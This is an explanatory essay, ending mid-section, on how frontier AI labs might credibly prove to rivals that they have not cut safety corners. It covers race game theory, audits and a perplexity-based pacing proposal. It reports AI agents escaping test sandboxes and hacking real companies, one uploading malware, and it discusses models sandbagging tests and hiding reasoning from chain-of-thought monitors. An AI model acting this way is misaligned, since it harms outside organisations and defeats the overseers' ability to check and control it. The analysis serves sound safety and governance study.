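# How an AI lab could credibly prove to rivals that it has not cut safety corners

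## What would a lab have to prove, and why would rivals care?

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They compete for customers, investors and researchers, and their leaders also say that the technology could do catastrophic harm. So each lab has reason to take its time over safety and to worry about competitors that take less. A lab that could prove it had been careful would relieve some of that worry for the others. But competitors cannot see most of the relevant work, and it is not obvious what the proof would consist of.

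The problem became public on the morning of 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI endorsed the essay an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in the evening.

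Agreeing that everyone should slow down is easier than slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, laid out three steps, but Anthropic committed to taking only one of them on its own, which is to give outside evaluators nearly the access an employee has. The other two require frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits, and then governments, including authoritarian ones, to coordinate. Altman sounded more willing to start without the others. Kanchwala, in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Still, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the industry's proposals depend on collaboration and, to an extent, on regulation.

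Anthropic had stated the condition more bluntly in June in *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. Lawfare quotes the company as saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same "in a verifiable manner". According to Dawn, it also said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish little else. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

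Amodei asked for "pacing", by which he meant that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that third parties confirm it. A rival would therefore mostly have to verify how careful a lab has been, which is harder to describe than a full stop.

### Safety work, and what it means to cut corners

Safety effort is the people, computing power, time and decisions that a lab devotes to finding and reducing the dangers of its models. It includes testing, for instance, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. It also includes safeguards that block such uses, and security to prevent anyone from stealing the model and running it without those safeguards. Another part is alignment research, the search for ways to make a model reliably do what its developers intend and to look inside it to see what it is doing.

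The last ingredient is willingness to hold a model back when something looks wrong, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists alongside careful training and tested safeguards. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said it would slow work on its model Astra because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that the company also paused parts of its frontier development that month, after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

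Cutting corners means skipping, shrinking or overriding safety work that the lab had promised or that its own risk assessment called for. A lab might drop a test, give its testers four days instead of the planned four weeks, or release a model over the objections of the team that examined it. This definition holds a lab to its own standards, so a lab that promised very little has few corners to cut. A rival would therefore want to read the promises before asking whether the lab kept them.

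A lab that cuts no corners may still have an unsafe model. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning but said he believed the company was trying its best and did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. By his account, a lab can work as hard as anyone could ask and still be dangerous, because nobody knows how to align superintelligence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that week that, in his view, no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Proving effort therefore falls short of proving safety. It may still be worth doing, because each lab chooses how much effort to make and might match a rival's.

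### The claim in pieces

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) imagined a developer who asks whether competitors "will follow best practices rather than cut corners to gain an advantage". At the time, companies were publishing ethics principles that outsiders had no way to check. To improve on this, they proposed ten mechanisms, from third-party audits to precise measurement of computing power. They focused on verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. They did not ask for certainty, and they conceded that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

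"We have not cut corners" is too baggy to be a verifiable claim as it stands. Suppose a lab has promised to test, before every release, whether the new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The assurance that a rival wants then comes apart into four statements:

- The lab did the work it promised. The test took place, on the model in question, before the release.
- It did the work properly. The testers had the skill, time and access to bring out the worst the model could do. Someone who gives up after an afternoon can truthfully report finding nothing.
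- It acted on the findings. If the test showed a danger, the lab added safeguards or held the model back, and no manager moved the threshold after seeing the score.
- It left no riskier project out. There was no other model, perhaps a stronger one that only the company's own staff use, that never went through the test.

A lab can satisfy any one of these and fail the next, and each calls for different evidence. Dated records could show whether a test happened. Judging the test's quality takes an expert. To learn whether the findings mattered, a checker has to trace a decision through the company and see who knew what, and when.

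The claim that no projects have been omitted is the most awkward to check, because the checker has to establish that something does not exist. Within a week of releasing Astra, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. An outsider who studied only Astra would have missed the company's strongest system, although keeping a model unreleased is no sign of carelessness. Altman has said that the labs' earlier safety frameworks dealt mainly with the deployment of finished models, and that attention now has to shift to what happens during development. A lab could therefore have kept every promise about release without examining its riskiest training runs.

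In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay from before the US election of November 2024, the 2020 report's first author, Miles Brundage, set a broader standard than not cutting corners. Outsiders should have high confidence that a developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, enable someone else to cause one, or let thieves take its technology and do so. They should also be confident that its statements about risks, safeguards and uses are "complete and accurate", and that it is not planning deliberate harm, with visible warning if that changed. The condition about statements comes closest to the claim that a lab has not cut safety corners, and its most demanding requirement is completeness. Brundage noted that no testing before release had come near his standard at the time.

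Both works give the same reason rivals would care. Brundage and colleagues expected verifiable claims to reduce the pressure to cut corners for a competitive edge, and Brundage wrote that "it's easier to play it safe when you know others are doing so". This is plausible, though formal models of AI races also allow for rivals to respond by taking more risks.

### Who needs convincing

Competing companies would use the evidence most directly, to decide how fast to move themselves. They need it early, because a company that drops its own tests in February to keep up with a rival gains little from learning in March that the rival tested its model properly in January.

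Rivals are also a hostile audience. When Amodei's essay appeared, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read it as a case for concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A slowdown that froze everyone's position would benefit the leader, so competitors have reason to discount the leader's stated concerns, even if they are sincere. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt.

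The rivals a lab needs to convince would also benefit most from what it disclosed. A full record of safety testing could show how the lab trains its models, where those models are weak and what it plans to release next. From a refusal alone, rivals can't tell whether a lab is careful and protecting its business or careless and hiding an embarrassing record.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) describes an ideal scheme, which would demonstrate one party's compliance to another while keeping the most important secrets of both secure. Companies already have a partial version in the neutral auditor, who sees the confidential material and tells rivals only the conclusion. The rivals then have to trust the auditor, which may or may not be easier than trusting the lab.

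Foreign labs, and the governments behind them, have the same doubts and fewer ways to resolve them. No regulator can compel both Chinese and American companies to open their files, and Anthropic has said, as Verdict reported, that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". For a government, a false assurance is also a military matter. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in September, arguing that the Chinese would not pause. Amodei accepted a version of this argument, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals. The Oxford researchers doubt that industry alone would build verification tools secure enough to meet states' demands in arms control. Evidence about OpenAI that satisfies Google might not satisfy Beijing, and evidence about a Chinese lab that satisfies its Chinese rivals might not satisfy American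 labs.

Regulators are in some ways the easiest to satisfy, because they don't sell a competing product and, where the law allows, can demand documents and keep them confidential. But their needs are more exacting, since they have to compare several companies against one standard and, after an accident, trace the steps that led to it. Regulation can also help with the secrecy problem. As Brundage noted, when a rule requires companies to share certain information, none of them takes the commercial risk of going first. But a regulator's conclusion from confidential evidence will reassure a rival only if the rival trusts that the regulator checked thoroughly.

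### What makes evidence credible

All three audiences start out uncertain, and the value of any piece of evidence depends on how much it should change their beliefs. Credible evidence is evidence that a careful lab is much more likely to produce than a careless one. Knowing that careful labs usually pass an audit is of little use to a rival that doesn't know how often careless labs pass.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab is careful. The lab then passes an audit that careful labs pass 95% of the time and careless labs pass 40% of the time. If 100 careful labs and 100 careless labs took this audit, 95 of the 135 that passed would be careful. The rival should therefore raise its estimate to about 70%, which still leaves about a 30% chance that the lab is careless.

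Now make the audit harder to fool, so that careless labs pass only 10% of the time. There are 105 passes, 95 of them by careful labs, and the probability rises to about 90%. Nothing about the careful labs has changed. In general, with *p* for the rival's starting probability, *c* for the pass rate of careful labs and *r* for that of careless ones, the probability after a pass is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*r*).

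An audit's credibility depends mainly on how reliably it fails careless labs. If the first audit never failed a careful lab, so that *c* rose from 95% to 100% while *r* stayed at 40%, a pass would raise the rival's confidence only to about 71%.

The suspicion described above matters because the effect of an audit also depends on what the rival believed beforehand. A competitor who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the lab is careful would raise that estimate to about 37% after a pass in the weaker audit and about 70% after a pass in the stronger one. A hostile rival can therefore have good reasons to remain unconvinced by evidence that would reassure a neutral observer.

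A careless lab can pass an audit if the test is easy, if the lab chooses what the auditor sees, or if it behaves well only while someone is looking. Brundage cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a cautionary example. The company programmed diesel cars to run cleaner during official tests than on the road. It deceived regulators even though cars are far simpler than frontier models and regulators had been testing their exhaust for decades.

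The same arithmetic applies to public statements. On 12 September any chief executive could have endorsed a slowdown, whatever was happening inside the company. If a careless lab is as likely as a careful one to post "I agree", then *c* equals *r* and the probability does not change. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, made this point from experience that week, citing tech companies' long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

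## Does proof of a rival's caution make a lab more cautious?

If a lab's evidence changes its rivals' minds about it, whether they then take more care themselves depends on what they stand to gain by doing so. Researchers have used game theory to work out what each competitor would do given what it expects the others to do. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor can gain by changing only its own.

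### Racing to the precipice

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI turns out well equals the winner's safety level. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster, however careful the losers were.

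A team receives 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is enmity. When *e* equals 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solved this game for teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With two teams, enmity of 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give a chance of disaster that rises as teams know more, from 0% to 33% to 42%.

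Teams that know nothing about capability have little reason to cut safety. Each has an even chance of winning, and trimming safety by 0.01 raises that chance by only half a percentage point, a gain that the extra risk of disaster cancels out. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, close races are the dangerous ones. At enmity 1, the leader can keep its safety level no higher than its lead, because at any higher level the other team would gain by skimping on safety to overtake it. A lead of 0.2 therefore means an 80% chance of disaster.

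This ranking does not always hold. With enmity of 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the same formulas give 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also let luck play a part, so that the highest score does not always win. They found that public knowledge of capability is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where a small lead usually settles the outcome. In one numerical example, the ranking flips when a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. In less decisive races public knowledge is safer, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less hard. They cite the missile race of the 1950s as a case where ignorance made a race worse. American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and built quickly, then learned in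 1961 that they had 40 missiles to the Soviets' four.

All of these results concern knowledge of capability. Neither model varies what a team can see of its rival's safety effort, and neither includes both careful and careless teams for an audit to tell apart. When capabilities are public in these models, each team can calculate how much safety a rational rival will choose, so proof would be redundant, but real labs can't do that calculation. The capability result still points to a risk in proving care, because a detailed report of safety tests could also show a competitor how close the race is.

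### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs are equally capable and can differ only in safety effort. Each chooses to be careful or to cut corners without seeing the other's choice. The invented numbers below show what a lab gets from each combination, counting both its profits and its exposure to danger.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Lab cuts corners | 3 | 2 |

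A lab that is careful while its rival cuts corners does worst, because it loses business and is still exposed to the danger from the rival's model. If the rival is careful, cutting corners brings in extra revenue, but in this version not enough to make up for the extra danger, so the lab's payoff is 3 instead of the 4 it would get by being careful too.

Let *p* be the probability the lab assigns to its rival being careful. Being careful is worth 4*p* on average, and cutting corners is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The lab should be careful only if 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, so *p* must be at least two thirds.

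Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Both labs want the same outcome, but each will do its part only if it is confident enough that the other will too, so mutual carelessness is as stable as mutual care. Credible evidence can provide that confidence. Passing the weaker of the two hypothetical audits in the previous section would be just enough to persuade a rival that began 50% confident in the lab. A rival that began at 20% would keep cutting corners unless the lab passed the stronger audit.

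Both labs have to provide evidence. If only one lab opens itself to an audit, its rival may be reassured, but the audited lab still has no reason to believe that the rival is careful. The rival can work this out, and will wonder how long the audited lab will stay careful.

Some lab leaders talk as if they faced an assurance problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed that he would prefer that. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both answers, along with Amodei's remark that an enforceable agreement is very hard to reach. Enforcement would hardly matter if the labs faced only an assurance problem.

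### When cheating pays

Suppose instead that cutting corners against a careful rival is worth 5, with the other payoffs unchanged, perhaps because the first lab to reach some milestone keeps most of the customers. Cutting corners is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, and being careful is still worth 4*p*. The difference in favour of cutting corners is 2 − *p*, which is always at least 1, so a lab does better by cutting corners even if it is certain that its rival is careful.

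This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both labs would prefer payoffs of 4 each to 2 each, but no proof of caution will produce that outcome, and a perfect audit would only confirm that cheating the rival is profitable. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described something similar without a formal model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarizes their account: one company cuts back its safety testing to gain ground, and the others do the same. They end up in roughly the same relative positions, each investing less in safety than it would like.

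A penalty can make evidence of a rival's caution matter again. If a regulator imposes a fine worth 1.5 on any lab that cuts corners, a lab gets 3.5 from cutting corners against a careful rival and 0.5 if both cut corners. The lab should then be careful whenever it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to be careful. If the regulator catches only half of the labs that cut corners, the fine has to be 3 to have the same effect.

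Repeated dealings can keep two labs careful without a regulator if each stays careful until it sees the other cheat, and cuts corners from then on. Let δ be the value of the next round relative to the present one. A lab that cheats gets 5 once and then 2 per round, instead of 4 per round, so it doesn't gain by cheating if δ is at least 1/3. But if the other lab takes *k* rounds to notice, the cheat gets 5 in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes δ<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 1/3. With a delay of four rounds, δ must be at least 0.76. A lab that expects the race to end soon has a low δ, because there may be no later rounds in which to suffer the consequences.

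Each lab could also bind itself to be careful if and only if the other is. If both commitments hold and both labs can check, neither can get the 5, leaving only 4 each or 2 each. Some labs' policies contain a much looser version, a clause that lets them relax safeguards if rivals do. *The IAEA Solution* models a related bargain in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Under some conditions, the pact is self-enforcing.

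### Models in which labs can respond

Which game are the labs in? Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, derive the answer from profits and danger. Two firms choose how fast to develop, and danger begins once the more advanced firm passes a safety threshold. The threshold rises at a speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Write α for the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β for the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and λ for the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous it is to race. Then:

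- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms that start level at the threshold will not keep to a safe pace. Each would earn more if both raced, so there is no restraint for them to assure each other of.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the range between them is the assurance problem again. In a worked example with λ = 0.9, if a firm with a slight lead slows down against a rival that never will, it gets about 1.5% less than it would by racing. That small loss is enough to make racing the better reply.

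Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm's newest model stays hidden from its rival for a fixed time. A firm can race in secret during this delay and keep the lead it gains. When the danger is moderate, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as those from the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, knowing a rival's capability makes restraint easier, whereas in many of the cases that Armstrong and colleagues studied, it made disaster more likely. This seems to be because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose a safety level once and cannot react to one another, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating too. The sooner a firm's rivals would notice it accelerating, the less it can gain by doing so.

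*Racing to Ruin* comes closest to the question of visible caution, because in its model a firm sees when its rival stops developing, and stopping is permanent. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, the race ends by a definite point in every equilibrium, provided that the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further. If firms find out too slowly, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

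Fudenberg and Koh next considered that a rival might be a type that never stops. With little trust, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, they might both stop immediately or both race to the end. In this middle case, faster monitoring can backfire. A firm that would have stopped unconditionally now loses little by waiting for confirmation that the other has stopped, which can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop. Even faster monitoring restores it. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore be worse than none, which is a problem for anyone hoping to build up verification gradually.

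A third model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), calculates how much one lab's restraint reduces the risk of catastrophe. Three labs share that risk and compete for a prize that favours early arrival. Each starts with half of its computing power in capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A rule binding all three would bring it down to 6%. The scenario is illustrative, so how these outcomes compare matters more than the exact percentages. If the prize is small relative to what each lab would keep anyway, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

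Gan also raised the share of computing power that every lab spends on safety from 5% to 25%. The labs responded by moving faster, putting 75% into capability research. The chance of catastrophe fell to 54%, but it would have been 4% with a common limit on research. Gan therefore predicts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. The labs in this model can't choose to skimp on safety, so it provides little evidence about cutting corners. The result does suggest that labs may go faster when they are reassured by one another's safety work.

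### Disagreement, numbers and time

The two-lab game assumes that both labs agree on the payoffs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. Suppose one lab thinks careless development is very dangerous and puts the payoff for cheating at 3, while a more relaxed lab puts it at 5. The relaxed lab will cut corners whatever the worried lab proves. If the worried lab understands this, it will cut corners too. Because the labs disagree about the danger, a clean audit of the relaxed lab's past work would not help much, but evidence about the danger might help more.

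Adding labs makes assurance harder. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, and in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), the risk falls only on players who ignore safety. In reality, any lab's carelessness may cause an accident that harms careful labs too. Suppose there are five labs, and one careless lab is enough to cancel the benefit of the others' restraint. Each lab then needs to be two-thirds confident that all four of its rivals are careful. If it is 90% sure of each, and their choices are independent, it can be only 66% sure of all four, just below that threshold. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as well as the winner's, both sides also took less care, because each bore only part of the consequences of its own choices.

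Some labs will also respond to evidence less calmly than the arithmetic suggests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race of at least five rounds, choosing between safe and unsafe development. Players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. Companies may behave differently from volunteers in an experiment, but proof that the leader is careful might well do little to reassure a trailing lab.

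Finally, evidence describes the past, but a rival cares about what the lab will do next. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this problem for governments, focusing on how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. How a government behaves under today's constraints may reveal little about how it would behave after a large gain in power. Its intentions can also change, because new people take charge or the same people change their minds. Likewise, a lab that was careful in third place might behave differently with a large lead or a new chief executive.

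Even an agreement that works at first can become unsustainable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause development and monitor each other. Their computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed could catch up sooner. In the main example, the time available to respond shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to less than six after two years. Cooperation is sustainable only while the response time is at least 6.9 months, which lasts until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to about month 32.

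## Why is safety effort harder to verify than capability?

In the models above, cooperation depends on each side seeing what the other is doing. Real competitors can learn a lot about what a lab's AI models can do, but very little about how carefully the lab built them. The table gives an example of each of four kinds of claim a lab might make.

| Claim | Evidence that would confirm it | Who holds the evidence | How a lab could fake it |
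| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability: the model can break into a computer network | A demonstration that others can repeat | Anyone with access to the model, or only the lab if the model is unreleased | Train the model on the test's answers or, to make it look weak, train it to fail |
| Behaviour: the model does not deceive its users | Observations in many realistic situations, along with the model's reasoning and internal workings | Mostly the lab, since each user sees only a few conversations | Train the model to pass known tests, or report only the tests that went well |
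| Practice: the lab ran every test it promised and acted on the results | Dated test logs, records of decisions, interviews with staff | The lab and its employees | Backdate records, narrow a test until the model passes, or leave out a project |
| Resources: the lab spent a fifth of its computing power on safety | Payroll, budgets and computing logs | The lab and, in part, its cloud providers | Relabel ordinary product work as safety |

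Labs have started to publish claims about their practices and how they use resources. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. OpenAI runs a 20% computing overhead for safety monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't recalculate either company's figures without its internal records.

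Those records are also commercially sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could accelerate other developers.

More thorough model testing would not make up for missing records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that risk also depends on a company's hardware and governance, and that a model can cause harm even if it is never released. They would therefore give auditors access to training processes, governance records and staff as well as models. They also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems.

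### Proving a presence and proving an absence

One success is enough to prove a capability. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network and others can repeat the result, it can break into such networks, however often it failed before. It is harder to prove that a lab cut no safety corners, because that claim covers every project over many months. No number of properly run tests can establish it, because a single skipped test would refute it.

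A lab can prove parts of its safety record in the same way it proves a capability. For example, it can use dated logs to show that its testers spent four weeks on a particular model in March. But a lab that cut corners on another model could show the same logs, so they are weak evidence about the lab as a whole.

Proving that a model lacks a capability is also hard. Tests show the minimum a model can do, but it may be able to do much more. If testers can't get a model to help with a biological weapon, it may lack the knowledge, or they may have asked in the wrong way or run out of time. Its eventual users will have many more months to try, and better techniques.

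A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A lab could train it to fail certain tests, or the model might recognise a test and hold back without the lab intending it. Labs have usually wanted their models to look strong, so outsiders had more reason to doubt high scores than low ones. A rule restricting models above some capability level would give labs a reason to want low scores.

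### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed roughly this kind of rule in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that labs should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He also published OpenAI's own figures, while acknowledging that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gave every correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4. Better predictions lower it towards 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later, when the model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for doing them well.

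*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central idea that developers would commit to a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 30 November that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

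Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The most basic problem with using loss to measure capability is that it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss but score 127 and 149 on an index that combines many capability tests. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either (about 0.876, against 0.90) but scored only 137. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. According to Faisal, Kaplan concluded that loss tends to put a lower bound on capability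 but no upper bound.

Kaplan also thought the measure would be easy to game. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), summarizes his argument that a lab could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to something that occurs in real text, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick immediately, but detecting subtler versions would require reading the training code and data, and perhaps training the model further to bring out abilities the lab had hidden.

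His remaining worry was that a limit on pretraining would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of environments for such training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents.

Perplexity is also hard to compare across labs because it is measured per token, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give a certain word a one-in-four chance. One treats the word as a single token, for a perplexity of 4. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a one-in-two chance, for a perplexity of 2, although its prediction is no better. This problem looks fixable, since labs could score their models on the same text and measure perplexity per word. Larsen and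 colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared dataset fairly easily.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a start. They consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough), because perplexity is a concrete number. If auditors have to read a lab's training code to trust even a concrete number, they will need at least as much access to judge how careful the lab has been about safety.

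Even if the labs solved all of these problems and agreed on a perfect measure of capability, two labs could train models with identical scores, one after months of testing and the other after none. Rivals could use the measure to judge when a lab ought to take extra precautions and how fast it was moving, which matters a great deal in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. They couldn't use it to check whether the lab took the precautions. Pachocki's proposal has the same gap, since a lab may cross the limit once its monitoring is good enough, and perplexity does not measure monitoring. Kaplan would also test whether models can evade monitors. That would be useful, but the test measures the model, not the lab's precautions, and a lab could run it and ignore the result.

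### What accidents reveal about effort

The incidents of summer 2026 show why rivals cannot reliably judge how careful a lab is by how many accidents it has.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents, which were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had also hacked into at least one other company, Modal Labs. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three real organisations, and that one had uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems.

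OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out of their test environment. Anthropic's models didn't need to, because a misconfiguration had connected their test environment, which an outside partner had built, to the open internet. Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

It is hard to say how much of this was carelessness. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the accidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Checking that the test environment was sealed seems like basic care. But the accidents happened during cybersecurity tests, so a lab that skipped such tests could not have had them.

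Luck also matters, because serious accidents are rare even at careless labs. Suppose a careful lab has a 5% chance of one each year and a careless lab has a 10% chance. A rival that starts out 50% confident that a lab is careful should raise its estimate to only about 51% after a year without an accident. It would take 16 such years to raise the estimate as much as one pass in the weaker of the two hypothetical audits described earlier. An accident is more informative and would lower the estimate to 33%, but on average one careful lab in 20 would still have an accident in any given year.

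These figures hold only if everyone hears about every accident. Anthropic found its incidents by looking for them, and a lab that doesn't look may have nothing to report. If the careful lab finds and discloses 90% of its accidents and the careless lab only 20%, the careful lab has a 4.5% chance of announcing an accident each year, and the careless lab has a 2% chance. An announcement should then raise the rival's confidence that the lab is careful from 50% to 69%. So an announcement can count for or against a lab, depending on how hard careless labs look. In Anthropic's case it probably does both. The company searched and published what it found, but only after OpenAI's disclosure, and one of its incidents had by then gone unnoticed since January.

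The search also shows how much work it takes to establish that something did not happen. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* reports that Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and that the three incidents took place in six of them. Someone who read 300 of those runs at random would have had about a 1% chance of finding any of the six.

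Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that even the full review missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained the fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

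The company had favourable conditions for proving an absence, because it was searching its own files for something that leaves recognisable traces, such as web addresses. A rival would find it harder to check whether a lab skipped any safety tests, because a skipped test produces no transcript.

### Behaviour is getting harder to see

If records are hard to search and accidents are mostly luck, the models' behaviour might seem a better guide to how carefully a lab trained them. Labs rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Models that plan to cheat on a task have often written the plan there.

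In September, Pachocki warned that monitoring a model's written reasoning, one of the main ways to check whether it follows its users' intentions, was becoming less effective (Fortune, 2026). A model might, for example, solve a hard problem without writing out its reasoning, or write reasoning that leaves out what a monitor would object to.

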